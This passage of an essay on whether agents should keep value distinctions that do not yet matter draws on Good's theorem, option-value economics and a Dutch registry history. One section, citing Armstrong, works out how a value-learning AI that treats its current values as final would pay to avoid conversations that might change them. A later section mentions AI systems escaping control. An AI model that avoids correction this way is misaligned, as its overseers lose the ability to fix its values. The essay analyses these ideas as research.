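They also prove a rule for when to stop reflecting. Suppose each round of reflection uses resources worth c, and the expected gain falls with each round towards zero. The agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least c. With expected gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and c = 0.8, it should stop after three rounds, for an expected net gain of 3.2 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 4.6. If even the first expected gain is less than c, it should not reflect at all.

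### Good's theorem on free information

The result resembles a famous theorem about learning facts. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A horse called Eclipse might have one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything we know about the race. On the view Ayer was criticising, both probabilities are correct. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer ten years later in a three-page note.

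Good considers an agent that can either act now or first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂, and so on. If it acts now, it has to choose one act for all the results:

value of acting now = max over acts of [P(E₁)·EU(act | E₁) + P(E₂)·EU(act | E₂) + …]

If it looks first, it can choose the best act for each result:

value of looking first = P(E₁)·max EU(act | E₁) + P(E₂)·max EU(act | E₂) + …

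In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes the expected value of acting now as the maximum of an average, and the expected value of learning more first as an average of maxima, which can't be smaller. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever one learns. For the person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, looking outside first raised the expected value from 5.5 to 7.5.

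Others had found the idea before Good. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar theorem in a note that remained unpublished in Cambridge until Brian Skyrms found it in 1986. Savage also gave a proof in *The Foundations of Statistics*.

Good answered the objection that his argument shows only why to gather new evidence, not why to use the evidence one already has. He replied that existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. If consulting the record is free, an agent can expect to do at least as well by consulting it as by ignoring it. The steward's 10 and 2 are such a record, so on Good's assumptions, a steward who could keep and consult them for free would never have a reason to discard them.

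In London and Mohseni's theorem, reflection gives the agent new acts to choose from, which is why they can guarantee a strictly positive gain rather than just a non-negative one. In Good's theorem, the agent has the same acts before and after learning, and gains only if the news might change which one it picks.

Schwarz describes cases in which Good's conclusion fails. In one, someone would rather read a crime novel than a biography because they enjoy the suspense. If they read a plot summary first, they learn who the villain is, and the biography becomes the better choice. They are right to prefer choosing without the information. Good's proof assumes that learning a fact does not change the value of the acts, but learning who the villain is makes the novel less enjoyable to read.

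In another case, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she predicted that the agent would look out of a window, and $2 in a white box if she predicted that it would not. The agent thinks both predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, for an expected $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents in expectation by its current beliefs. A causal decision theorist should therefore refuse to look, even though looking is free.

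Reflection can go wrong in the same way as the plot summary. A steward who has always enjoyed a mixed bed might work out that half of it is second-rate and enjoy the whole bed less. If the steward values the bed at 6 today and expects to value it at 5 after reflection, the Refinement Reflection Principle fails and the theorem no longer guarantees a gain.

### Dilemmas, games and bargains

London and Mohseni apply their method to three harder problems. The first is a choice between options that serve different values, with no agreed way to weigh them. Suppose a plant order scores 6 for beauty and 3 for hardiness, while ordering nothing scores 4 and 5. The steward then notices that the order could arrive in spring, scoring 7 and 6, or in autumn, scoring 5 and 0. The original order's scores are the averages of these, but spring delivery is better than every other option on both values, so the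 steward can choose it without weighing beauty against hardiness.

The theorem is weaker than the example may suggest. It shows that reflection has some chance of finding an option that wins on every count, but this follows almost entirely from the assumption that the agent's beliefs already leave room for a range of such outcomes.

The second problem is a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. New information can hurt a player in a game, because the opponent may respond to it. London and Mohseni argue that splitting an action should still help the two players as a pair. If both prefer the same version of the action, the other version drops out, and their combined payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero. The theorem as stated assumes only that the changes in the two players' payoffs are not perfectly opposed, but its proof assumes more, including that the changes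 do not tend to move in opposite directions. The result also does not apply to chess or poker, where the rules keep the players' interests opposed.

Bargaining is the most persuasive of the three. If the arborist and the baker cut their orange in half, each gets half of what they want. Once they think of separating the seeds from the rind, both payoffs rise from 1/2 to 1. London and Mohseni prove that both sides can expect to gain whenever there is some chance they weigh the parts differently. The expected gain is largest when their weights are exactly opposed.

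### The steward reflects

The arborist and the baker can peel an orange. The steward can buy a lot, but nobody can choose to "buy a lot and get an A". London and Mohseni's proof requires the finer acts to be available, and for an idle distinction like the steward's, they are not.

Suppose the steward expects A and B each to be worth 6, and reflection is equally likely to show that they are worth 10 and 2 or 2 and 10. What the steward can expect per plant depends on whether anyone can separate the kinds:

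| | Without reflecting | After reflecting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind available at no charge | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Either kind available, sorting costs 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Mixed lots only | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the first row, the steward reflects and then picks the better kind, as the theorem assumes. In the second, the steward pays for sorting and gets 10 − 3 = 7. If sorting cost 4 or more, the steward would keep buying mixed lots and gain nothing. In the third, the steward learns which kind is better but buys the same lots as before, which are worth 6 per plant whichever kind that is.

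The stopping rule can lead an agent in this position to stop reflecting too soon. Suppose the nursery would pick out either kind by hand free of charge, but the steward has never thought of asking. The steward could spend one round of reflection on the merits of A and B and a second on ways of ordering from the nursery, with each round using up 1 unit of value. Under the rule, the steward stops at once because the first round gains nothing by itself. Both rounds together would have gained 4 units and used up 2. The rule depends on gains shrinking from one round to the next, but the gain from thinking about an idle distinction may come only after some other discovery.

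Reflection can still be useful without any sorting if it changes the value of an entire lot. In the earlier example of the undecided steward, B was worth 2 and reflection was equally likely to put A at 10 or 4, making a lot worth 6 or 3 per plant. If the steward chooses now, an alternative worth 5 is better than a lot, which averages 4.5. Reflecting first yields 6 half the time and 5 the other half, for an average of 5.5. This gain of 0.5 requires no finer act, so it is the kind that Good described. To obtain it, the steward needs to know B's value and the mix of the lots. Someone who had kept only the 4.5 could learn that A is worth 10 but could not work out how that changes the value of a lot.

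Now suppose the steward has discarded the distinction, so the utility function assigns 6 to every plant. The steward then gives no probability to u₁ and u₂ being different, which violates the second of London and Mohseni's conditions. The expected gain from reflection is therefore zero in all three rows of the table, and the steward would not spend even a minute on it, even if a sorter were available for free. If the steward concluded anyway that A plants matter far more, perhaps after reading about pollinators, the utility function could not represent that conclusion, because it has one entry for both kinds. The steward could only raise or lower the value of every plant, or rebuild the distinction, which would take some effort.

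Even with two entries, the steward closes the question of which kind is better if it records both as 6 and treats those values as final. To keep the question open, the steward has to keep the possible pairs, 10 and 2 or 2 and 10, or at least a note that one kind may turn out to be much better. On the event view, the steward can also keep it open by storing no values for the two kinds.

### When the reflection is someone else's

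Many agents act for other people, who can do the reflecting even if the agent sees no reason to. An agent that manages the garden for its owners might discard the distinction, wait for the owners to decide, and then add their answer to its values.

Whether this works depends on how the agent treats what it hears. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, describes a proposal Daniel Dewey made in 2011 for giving AI systems human values. The system considers many possible sets of values and weights each by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose such a system gives equal weight to two possibilities, that A is worth 10 and B is worth 2, or that A is worth 2 and B is worth 10. An owner, asked to compare the kinds, picks A. Assume the owner makes mistakes by the same formula as before, so that someone who values A at 8 more than B picks A 88% of the time.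 The weight on the first possibility then rises from 50% to 88%, and the expected value of A becomes about 9.05. After subtracting 3 for sorting, a sorted plant is worth 6.05, slightly more than one from a mixed lot.

If the system has discarded every candidate in which the kinds differ, only the pair 6 and 6 is left. Every other pair has a weight of 0, and evidence can't raise it because any number multiplied by 0 is 0. The system would attribute the owner's answer to chance, and would do the same with the next hundred answers.

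The objection is partly right, because an agent that can ask its owners does not need to have stored the correct values, or even a good guess at them. But it does need some candidate values in which A and B differ, a way to tell the plants apart when the owners talk about them, and owners who have not merged the two kinds themselves.

An agent may also have a reason to avoid conversations that could change its values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an agent that learns its values from people faces a conflict between following its current values and learning its future ones, which can lead it to manipulate the learning. Suppose an agent can freely pick A or B, and treats its present values, 10 for A and 2 for B, as final. It expects that a conversation with its owners is equally likely to leave those values alone or to reverse them.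 If it avoids the conversation, it will pick A and get 10. If it has the conversation, it will pick B half the time, which is worth only 2 by its present values, so it will average 6. By those values, it should give up as much as 4 to avoid the conversation.

An agent that treats the same numbers as a guess about what the owners want, and thinks the reverse is just as likely, already values both kinds at 6. It expects to get 10 after hearing the answer, so it should give up as much as 4 to have the conversation. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent, which avoids the conflict entirely.

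### Changes that are not refinements

London and Mohseni's theorem covers only one way values can change. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, distinguishes three. Clara refines a value when she starts to count other kinds of deception, and not only false statements, as dishonest. Bob develops a new value when he comes to care about compassion while still caring about courage. Anna replaces a value when she changes her mind about the moral standing of animals and gives up meat.

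Keeping an old distinction helps most with refinement and replacement, and only when the new values separate the same things the old ones did. If the steward comes to care about scent, a record of the difference between A and B will help only if the two kinds smell different. Ammann argues that people often meet situations they have no values about yet, because nobody starts out with a complete picture of the world. Saved distinctions could not cover all of these situations.

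A value can also develop in more than one way. In Ammann's example, a child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to think that a state with a monopoly on force is the best way to keep the peace. The two adults would disagree about whether to abolish the army, a question the child has never considered.

The reflection condition is hardest to meet when people change the most. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that becoming a parent, for example, can change both what people know and what they care about in ways they cannot foresee, and that the principles of rational choice give no guidance on such decisions. Steele and Stefánsson, who suggested averaging over the judgements of a better-informed self, think this is too pessimistic. But they list several conditions that must hold before today's value has to equal the expected later one. The person must expect stable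 probabilities for events, be sure that their awareness will grow and that nothing else about them will change, and not care which set of values they end up with. They accept that their principle may rarely apply.

Suppose the steward values both kinds at 6 and is about to spend a year at a nursery that grows only A. People who work there nearly always come to value A at 10 and B at 2. The steward should defer to them and value A at 10 now if they have learned something about plants, but has no reason to if they have merely grown attached to what they see every day. The later steward would pay 3 for sorted A plants and count the purchase as a gain of 1, while the present steward would count it as a loss of 3.

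Steele and Stefánsson answer that we should defer only to future selves who have become more enlightened. The steward would ask what a year at the nursery would teach someone who did not become attached to the plants, and average over the possible answers. A sceptic can reply that nobody has probabilities for judgements they can't yet imagine making, but Steele and Stefánsson think that past decisions of the same kind provide some. Someone changing careers may know that such changes sometimes bring moderately good surprises and sometimes moderately bad ones. The steward may know gardeners who started out indifferent between two kinds of plant and ended up with strong preferences, some for one kind and some for the other. That would be a reason to doubt that both kinds are worth exactly 6, though not a reason to prefer either one.

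## What keeping a distinction is worth

New actions, better world models and further reflection can each make an idle distinction matter to a decision. That is a reason to keep idle distinctions, but storing them takes resources and many will never matter. To decide whether to keep one, an agent has to measure the benefit of keeping it and the resources it takes up in the same units. Economists worked out how to do this in the 1970s for decisions about land.

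### Preserving what cannot be restored

Suppose a government can develop a wilderness now or wait. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the wilderness is. If the government waits, it may learn more about the wilderness before deciding whether to develop it, but if it develops now, the same information will arrive too late to use. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this gives preservation an extra value, which they called quasi-option value. The common method of replacing each uncertain benefit with its average, and developing if the benefits exceed the costs, omits this value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

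The "quasi" distinguishes it from "option value", which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964 as the extra worth of keeping a good available when future supply or demand is uncertain. Later research traced that extra worth to people's dislike of risk. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) explains that Arrow and Fisher's value arises even for someone who is indifferent to risk, because it comes from learning. Graham-Tomasi applies it to tropical rainforests, where people know roughly what the timber is worth but much less about the value of the standing forest. The prospect of better research is itself a reason to cut down less forest today, even though the research might show that the forest is worth less than people now think.

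For the steward, discarding the distinction corresponds to developing the land, and keeping it corresponds to preserving the land. But a developer usually needs resources to take the irreversible step and can often wait without using any, whereas the steward can discard the distinction without using resources but needs them to wait.

### Two periods of storage

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) divides the decision into two periods. In the first, an agent either takes the irreversible step or waits. It then learns whatever it was uncertain about. In the second, it can choose again only if it waited.

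Suppose keeping separate values for A and B takes the steward memory and effort valued at 0.2 per period. With probability p, a decision in the second period will depend on the distinction, perhaps because the nursery buys a sorting machine. The steward will then buy five plants and gain 1 on each by ordering sorted ones, as in the earlier example, so the distinction will be worth 5. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. Discarding the distinction now has a value of 0.

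If the steward has to decide once and for all, keeping the values for both periods is worth 5p − 0.4. This is positive only if p is above 8%. At 6% it comes to −0.1, so the steward should discard them.

But the steward can also keep the values for one period, find out whether the machine is coming, and discard them if it is not. The second 0.2 is then payable only if the distinction is live:

value of keeping for now = −0.2 + p × (5 − 0.2) = 4.8p − 0.2.

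This is positive if p is above 0.2/4.8, or about 4.2%. At 6% it is 0.088, so the steward should keep the values for now. The improvement from −0.1 is 0.188, the storage cost the steward expects to save in the second period (0.2 in the 94% of cases where the machine never arrives).

### Learning and the freedom to wait

An agent that holds off gains the freedom to take the irreversible step later, and it may also learn something first. Traeger separates the two gains by adding an intermediate case, an agent that can choose again in the second period but has learned nothing in the meantime. For the steward, the three cases are:

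K₁ = 5p − 0.4 (keep for both periods, come what may)

K₂ = −0.2 + max(5p − 0.2, 0) (choose again without news)

K₃ = 4.8p − 0.2 (choose again after learning)

Traeger calls K₂ − K₁ the simple option value, which is what the steward gains from being free to discard later. The quasi-option value, K₃ − K₂, is the gain from learning before making that choice.

| | p = 3% | p = 6% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
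| Keep for both periods (K₁) | −0.25 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Simple option value | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.144 | 0.188 | 0.18 |
| Keep, learn, choose again (K₃) | −0.056 | 0.088 | 0.28 |
| Best choice now | Discard | Keep | Keep |

At 6%, a steward without news would keep the values in the second period, because they are worth 0.3 on average and their upkeep is 0.2. Being free to discard them adds nothing without news, so the whole 0.188 comes from learning. At 3%, the values are worth 0.15 on average in the second period, so a steward without news would save 0.05 by discarding them. Learning adds another 0.144, but the total of 0.194 is less than the 0.25 that keeping would otherwise lose.

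If no news will come, the steward needs p above 8%, as in the once-and-for-all decision. The lower threshold of 4.2% applies only to a steward who expects to find out in time.

We can also see why learning is worth most at middling probabilities. Without news, the steward has two possible policies in the second period. Always keeping wastes 0.2 whenever the distinction is idle, an expected loss of 0.2 × (1 − p). Always discarding gives up 4.8 whenever it is live, an expected loss of 4.8p. The steward would choose whichever policy loses less, and learning removes that loss. The quasi-option value is therefore the smaller of the two amounts. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, and largest at 4%, where the two are equal. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) derives a general version of this result, in which the quasi-option value is the price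 of a call or a put, whichever is lower. (A call is the right to buy something later at a fixed price, and a put is the right to sell it.)

### The dispute over which value to use

Financial economists have a rival measure, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment. It is the most an agent can get if it can wait and learn, minus the most it can get if it must decide now for good. At 6%, the steward can get 0.088 by waiting and 0 by deciding now, because the best immediate decision is to discard, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.088. The quasi-option value is 0.1 higher because it compares learning with keeping the values throughout, which would lose 0.1. At 10%, keeping is the best immediate decision, and both measures give 0.18.

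Fisher argued in 2000 that the two measures were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the effect of postponing without learning. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, emphasise that the quasi-option value assumes the agent does not take the irreversible step in the first period. It can therefore be high even when waiting is a mistake. The steward's quasi-option value is 0.144 at 3%, where the right choice is to discard immediately.

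*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* argues that the quasi-option value is a poor guide to decisions. It uses an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book, a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget per period. Widgets sell for 200 now. Next period the price will move to either 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth 600. Waiting and building only if the price goes up is worth about 773, so the investor should wait.

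The Dixit-Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = 173, and waiting is the better choice whenever this value is positive. The quasi-option value is 227, which looks too small to justify giving up 600. To decide correctly, the investor must also add the simple option value of 545, which gives the same 773 they could have compared with 600 at the start. The paper adds that the quasi-option value requires a fixed final date, while people can put off many decisions indefinitely.

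Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is probably the simplest decision rule, but thinks the other two show more clearly where the gain comes from. A Dixit-Pindyck value of zero is also ambiguous. The steward's is zero if p is 0, when the steward should discard the values at once, and if p is 1, when the steward should keep them in both periods.

The dispute doesn't affect what the steward should do, since every measure gives the same answer when applied correctly. The easiest method is to calculate K₃ and keep the values if it is above 0. The quasi-option value then measures how much of the case for keeping them would disappear if the news never came, which at 6% is all of it.

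### Late, unreliable and expensive news

A steward will rarely learn for certain what the nursery is going to do. Imagine a forecast that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the machine is coming. At 6%, a steward who follows it has the values when they matter with a probability of 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054. Counting false alarms, the steward pays for a second period of storage with a probability of 0.148. Keeping is then worth

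−0.2 + (0.054 × 5) − (0.148 × 0.2) = 0.04.

With a forecast that is right only 80% of the time, the same calculation gives −0.007, and discarding becomes slightly better.

Graham-Tomasi proves that more informative news can't reduce the value of the best plan, in line with Good's theorem on free information. But news strengthens the case for flexibility only if it could be either good or bad.

Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for cases where the prospect of better information leads an agent to keep more options open. Graham-Tomasi warns that the effect is not universal, because staying flexible means giving something up, which may be worth more than the information. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. However, the effect fails for agents that are very reluctant to accept less in one period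 in return for more in another. This problem does not arise in the steward's calculation, which adds the two periods together.

Sometimes an agent can learn only by taking an irreversible step. In an example from Graham-Tomasi, finding out how much oil lies beneath a wilderness means developing part of it. The steward, however, can find out whether the values matter without discarding them, by storing them unused for a year.

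The news may also take more than one period to arrive. Suppose there is no deadline and the distinction has a 6% chance of becoming live in each period. A steward who waits for this will store the values for 1/0.06 periods on average, at a total cost of about 3.33, and then gain 4.8. Keeping is now worth 1.47 instead of 0.088 (ignoring any preference for earlier benefits). The threshold for p, the chance per period, is still about 4.2%, because the expected storage cost of 0.2/p is less than 4.8 only when p is above 0.2/4.8. A longer horizon therefore increases the expected gain when p is above the threshold, but doesn't make keeping worthwhile when p is below it. If p falls over time, the steward should keep the values at first and discard them once p drops below the threshold.

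### Rebuilding a discarded distinction

So far, discarding has been permanent. But the steward might be able to work out the 10 and the 2 again, for instance by growing a bed of each kind. Suppose there is an even chance of doing this in time, at no cost. Discarding is then worth 0.5 × 5p = 2.5p instead of 0, and keeping is better only if

4.8p − 0.2 > 2.5p,

which requires p to be above about 8.7%. (If the steward also has to pay 0.2 to store the rebuilt values, the threshold is 8.3%.) At 6%, discarding is now worth 0.15 and keeping only 0.088, so the earlier recommendation is reversed.

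Rebuilding usually takes some effort. If the steward is certain to succeed but has to spend 1 on rebuilding, discarding is worth 4p, and keeping is better only when p is above 25%. If rebuilding costs 3, the threshold falls to about 7.1%. Graham-Tomasi describes Jones and Ostroy's definition of flexibility, which covers such cases. One position is more flexible than another if an agent can reach more new positions from it at any given cost. Complete irreversibility is the extreme case, in which no amount of spending can undo the change.

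An agent can rebuild a discarded distinction only if it still has a source for the values. If it manages a garden for the owners, it can ask them again, provided they are still around. If it learned the values from experience, it can repeat the experience, though that may take a season. Old accounts might also show what the agent once paid for each kind of plant. If the utility function was the only record, the agent can't recover the distinction.

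The steward should also ask how likely it is that the distinction could be rebuilt when a decision depends on it, since the chance may be lower then than in general. For example, the owners might sell the garden, and the new owner might switch to a nursery with a sorting machine. The distinction would then begin to matter just as the people who could explain it left.

To rebuild the old values, the compressed steward must also know that they existed, but its accounts show no loss and so give it no reason to look for them. A short note would help, such as "A and B used to have different values; ask the owners." Suppose this note costs 0.02 per period and gives the steward an even chance of rebuilding the values in time, and that the steward has no chance without it. Replacing the values with the note is then worth 2.48p − 0.02. At p = 6%, this is about 0.129, compared with 0.088 for keeping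 the values and 0 for discarding everything. The note is the best of the three options for any p between about 0.8% and 7.8%.

The original question offered only all or nothing, and adding a third option changed the answer. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, similarly finds that some conclusions about quasi-option value need modifying when land can be developed to any degree, rather than only fully or not at all.

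### When the probability is exactly zero

If storing a distinction uses resources worth c per period and the distinction is worth v when live, keeping it for now is worthwhile when p is above c/(v − c). This threshold can be very low. If c is 0.0001 and v is 5, it is about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. An agent therefore only needs to estimate p well enough to tell whether it is above the threshold.

An agent that sets p to exactly 0 is always below the threshold, so it will discard the distinction to save a millionth of a unit, even if the distinction would be worth a million units in some situation it has ruled out. The argument for discarding makes the same assumption in its third premise, which gives future uses no weight.

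A probability of 0 is sometimes reasonable, as when the garden closes for good tomorrow and the steward will never choose between plants again. More often, an agent arrives at 0 because it cannot think of a use. Before anyone had invented a sorting machine, a steward might have thought of no use for the 10 and the 2, but would have been wrong to conclude that p was 0.

### Probabilities for uses nobody has thought of

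Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have overlooked something, even though it is hard to see how anyone could assign a probability to something they have not imagined. These situations may involve new technologies, unusually complicated decisions, or circumstances like those that have surprised the agent before. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that an agent that recognises such a situation add the modest catch-all mentioned earlier to its decision, and give it a probability and a value.

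Preferences can show how much weight an agent gives to this catch-all. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, someone would prefer having a child in all the circumstances they can describe, but on balance prefers not to. This is consistent if they expect the circumstances they cannot describe to be bad enough. Likewise, a steward who gives up 0.2 to store the values, when all the uses they can name are worth less than that, must expect something from uses they cannot name. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014) builds a full theory along these lines. It derives from an agent's choices both a probability of discovering unknown consequences and a utility for consequences that the agent cannot imagine and that may not even exist.

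These methods describe the weight an agent already gives to the unknown, not the weight it should give. One check is to average the figures that further thought might lead to, as with values. If the steward expects to settle on either 2% or 10%, with equal probability, p should be 6% now.

Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, gives a way of basing the figure on past surprises. An agent can't assign a probability to a particular invention it has never conceived of, but it can assign one to "the next thing I meet will be new to me". Suppose it has met T things so far, of which K were new at the time. Under one family of rules,

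P(the next thing is new) = (α·K + θ) / (T + θ).

A higher θ means the agent expected more novelty from the start, and a higher α means each past novelty makes it expect more. Schipper describes this with an urn that starts with a black ball, which stands for novelty and has weight θ. When the agent draws a coloured ball, it puts the ball back with another of the same colour. When it draws black, it puts the black ball back, adds more black with weight α, and adds a new colour with weight 1 − α.

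Suppose the steward has recorded the main development in the plant trade in each of 19 seasons, and in 8 of those seasons it was of a kind the steward had not seen before. With θ = 1 and α = 0, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1838, the probability of something new next season is 1/20, or 5%. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, it is (4 + 1)/20, or 25%. Most novelties would be unrelated to the difference between A and B. If one in four would make that difference matter to a decision, p is 1.25% under the first rule and 6.25% under the second, so the steward should discard the values under the first rule and keep them under the second.

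The record alone therefore doesn't settle the question. Schipper shows how to infer α and θ from an agent's choices between bets, so they are part of the agent's opinions, not facts about the plant trade. De Morgan's rule also depends only on the length of the record. It would give 5% even if all 19 developments had been new, which seems a poor fit for a trade that is changing quickly. But the probability of novelty is never exactly 0 for any values of α and θ that Schipper allows. The family also assumes that the order of surprises and repeats carries no information, which a steward whose 8 surprises all came in the last 8 seasons would have good reason to doubt.

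*Unawareness as a computational constraint* discusses a more basic objection from the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, that the outcomes we can conceive of may be too coarse to give any well-defined expected value. In the essay's example, someone estimating the value of a campaign against eating beef may already know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, which spend more days in bad factory-farm conditions per calorie. If a friend points out that the campaign could therefore do harm, they may change their estimate a great deal without learning any new facts. The steward's 6% could change just as easily in the same way.

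If so, it may be more honest to give a range than a single figure. With p anywhere from 1% to 10%, keeping the values is worth between −0.152 and 0.28, so expected value does not settle whether to keep them. Keeping could turn out worse than discarding by up to 0.152, and discarding worse than keeping by up to 0.28, so under Lazzati and Metelli's rule of minimising the largest possible loss, the steward should keep them. This answer depends on the ends of the range. If the upper end were 6%, discarding could be worse by only 0.088, and the rule would favour discarding.

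Simulations in *The Learning Trap* suggest when such guesses are likely to help. In one-off decisions without feedback, agents that turned their vague estimates into precise best guesses did no better than by flipping coins. When there was feedback, an agent that stuck to the status quo whenever its estimates were too vague never acted in 300 runs, so its estimates stayed vague. Another agent with equally vague estimates picked freely among the options it could not rank, and it did as well as one with precise probabilities.

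The steward's 6% for a single pair of plants may be little better than a guess. An agent with many idle distinctions can get a better estimate by keeping some and counting how many later affect a decision. If 3 out of 50 do in a typical period, 6% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next distinction of the same sort. An agent that discards every idle distinction as soon as it finds one will never have this record, because it won't notice when a discarded distinction would have helped.

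## When a kept distinction is useless or harmful

The calculations so far assume that whoever holds the 10 and the 2 when a decision depends on them will want what the present steward wants and act on it. But by then the steward may want something else, or someone else may run the garden. Writers on human extinction have debated a similar assumption.

### Options that fail when they matter most

One argument for preventing extinction, even if we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good on balance, is that later generations will know more and can still decide not to spread into space, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think this option has some value, but fairly little. To use it, future people would need good values, enough unselfishness to give up the benefits of settling space, and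 enough coordination to stop any one group from going ahead. People like that would probably settle space decently if they did go. Most of the expected harm lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI systems that have escaped human control, and those agents would not choose to stay out of space.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented figures for the value of settling space. The rows are two moral views that people might reach after careful reflection:

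| | Indifferent agents in charge | Good agents in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If the first view is right, good agents will realise this and stay at home, which turns the −10 into 0 but leaves the −100 unchanged. If the four cases are equally likely, the option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25, a gain of 2.5. If indifferent agents used the option as well as good ones, the gain would be 28.75.

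*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this objection. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who argues that if thoughtful altruists end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. DiGiovanni adds that people might settle distant parts of space before they have finished reflecting, and then be too far apart to coordinate. Neither argument eliminates the option's value. Gloor thinks the option still makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future whose value probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, and found that the option was worth 0.07.

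The same objection applies to stored values. Suppose that when the sorting machine arrives, the garden is equally likely to have a careful steward or a careless one. For the careful steward, the 10 and the 2 are worth 5, as before. The careless steward has let most of the garden die, so knowing which plants to save could be worth 50, but he never opens the ledger. Multiplying the average stake of 27.5 by the 50% chance of a careful steward gives the record a value of 13.75. Its actual value is (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 0) = 2.5, because the steward with more to gain from the record doesn't use it.

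But 2.5 may still be enough to justify keeping the values. If the machine has a 10% chance of arriving and storage reduces value by 0.2 per period, keeping them for now is worth 0.1 × (2.5 − 0.2) − 0.2 = 0.03. The gain comes from partly good futures, in which a well-meaning steward is in charge but would not know without the record that A is worth more than B. A careless steward makes the record less useful but does no damage with it.

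### When misuse outweighs the benefit

Suppose a dishonest steward secretly sells plants from the garden. Without the ledger, the steward would take plants at random, and the garden would lose an average of 6 per plant. With the ledger and the sorting machine, the steward would take only A plants, and the garden would lose 4 more per plant.

Let g be the chance that the steward in charge is careful, and h the extra loss if not. If the machine has a 10% chance of arriving, and storage costs the same whoever is in charge, then

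value of keeping for now = 0.1 × [5g − (1 − g)·h − 0.2] − 0.2.

| Chance of a careful steward | Otherwise nobody uses the record (h = 0) | Otherwise thief takes one plant (h = 4) | Otherwise thief takes ten plants (h = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.17 |
| 50% | 0.03 | −0.17 | −1.97 |
| Break-even chance | 44% | 69% | 94% |

Keeping a distinction can be a mistake because misuse is likely or because it would be very harmful. Making storage free would not always help, since it would only raise the −1.97 to −1.75. Good's theorem, which implies that a free record is never worth discarding, assumes that the agent who consults the record shares the aims of the agent who kept it.

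Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option to refrain, for altruistic reasons, from settling space is very unlikely to have negative value, because people with that motive would rarely refrain when we would want them to go ahead. They accept that options in general can be harmful if later agents have bad values or poor judgement. A ledger can be harmful in the same way, because its holder can use it for any purpose.

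### The Dutch population register

In the 1930s the Netherlands was building a register of its whole population. H. W. Methorst, who ran the national statistical office, reported in 1938 that the register would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplifying local government and helping social research. Germany invaded in 1940. Seltzer and Anderson (2001) recount in *The Dark Side of Numbers* that by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. These registers and the accompanying identity cards helped the authorities find people and deport them to the death camps.

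The Dutch population register recorded religion, but the German occupiers wanted to classify people by descent. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes 2006) describes how they ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register in early 1941. As far as Croes knows, hardly anyone refused. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jews because they had at least three Jewish grandparents. Officials copied the details onto the cards in the population register and compiled a separate card index, which the Germans used in choosing whom to deport. The occupiers had to collect the information on descent, but they already had a system that kept track of everyone and officials who were good at running it.

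Only 27% of the Jews in the Netherlands survived, compared with 60% in Belgium and 75% in France. Historians disagree about how much of this difference registration explains. J. C. H. Blom, whose work Croes reviews, puts great weight on the nearly complete register and on identity cards that were hard to forge. Other explanations include the strength of the SS in the occupation government, the lack of forests to hide in, and a resistance movement that organised late.

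Croes doubts explanations that rely on registration, because officials registered Jews the same way in every Dutch town, yet 12% survived in Winschoten and 52% in Enschede. Croes concludes that registration did not doom people by itself and could at most make persecution easier. However, registration could still have raised the number of deaths in every town, and comparing the towns cannot show by how much.

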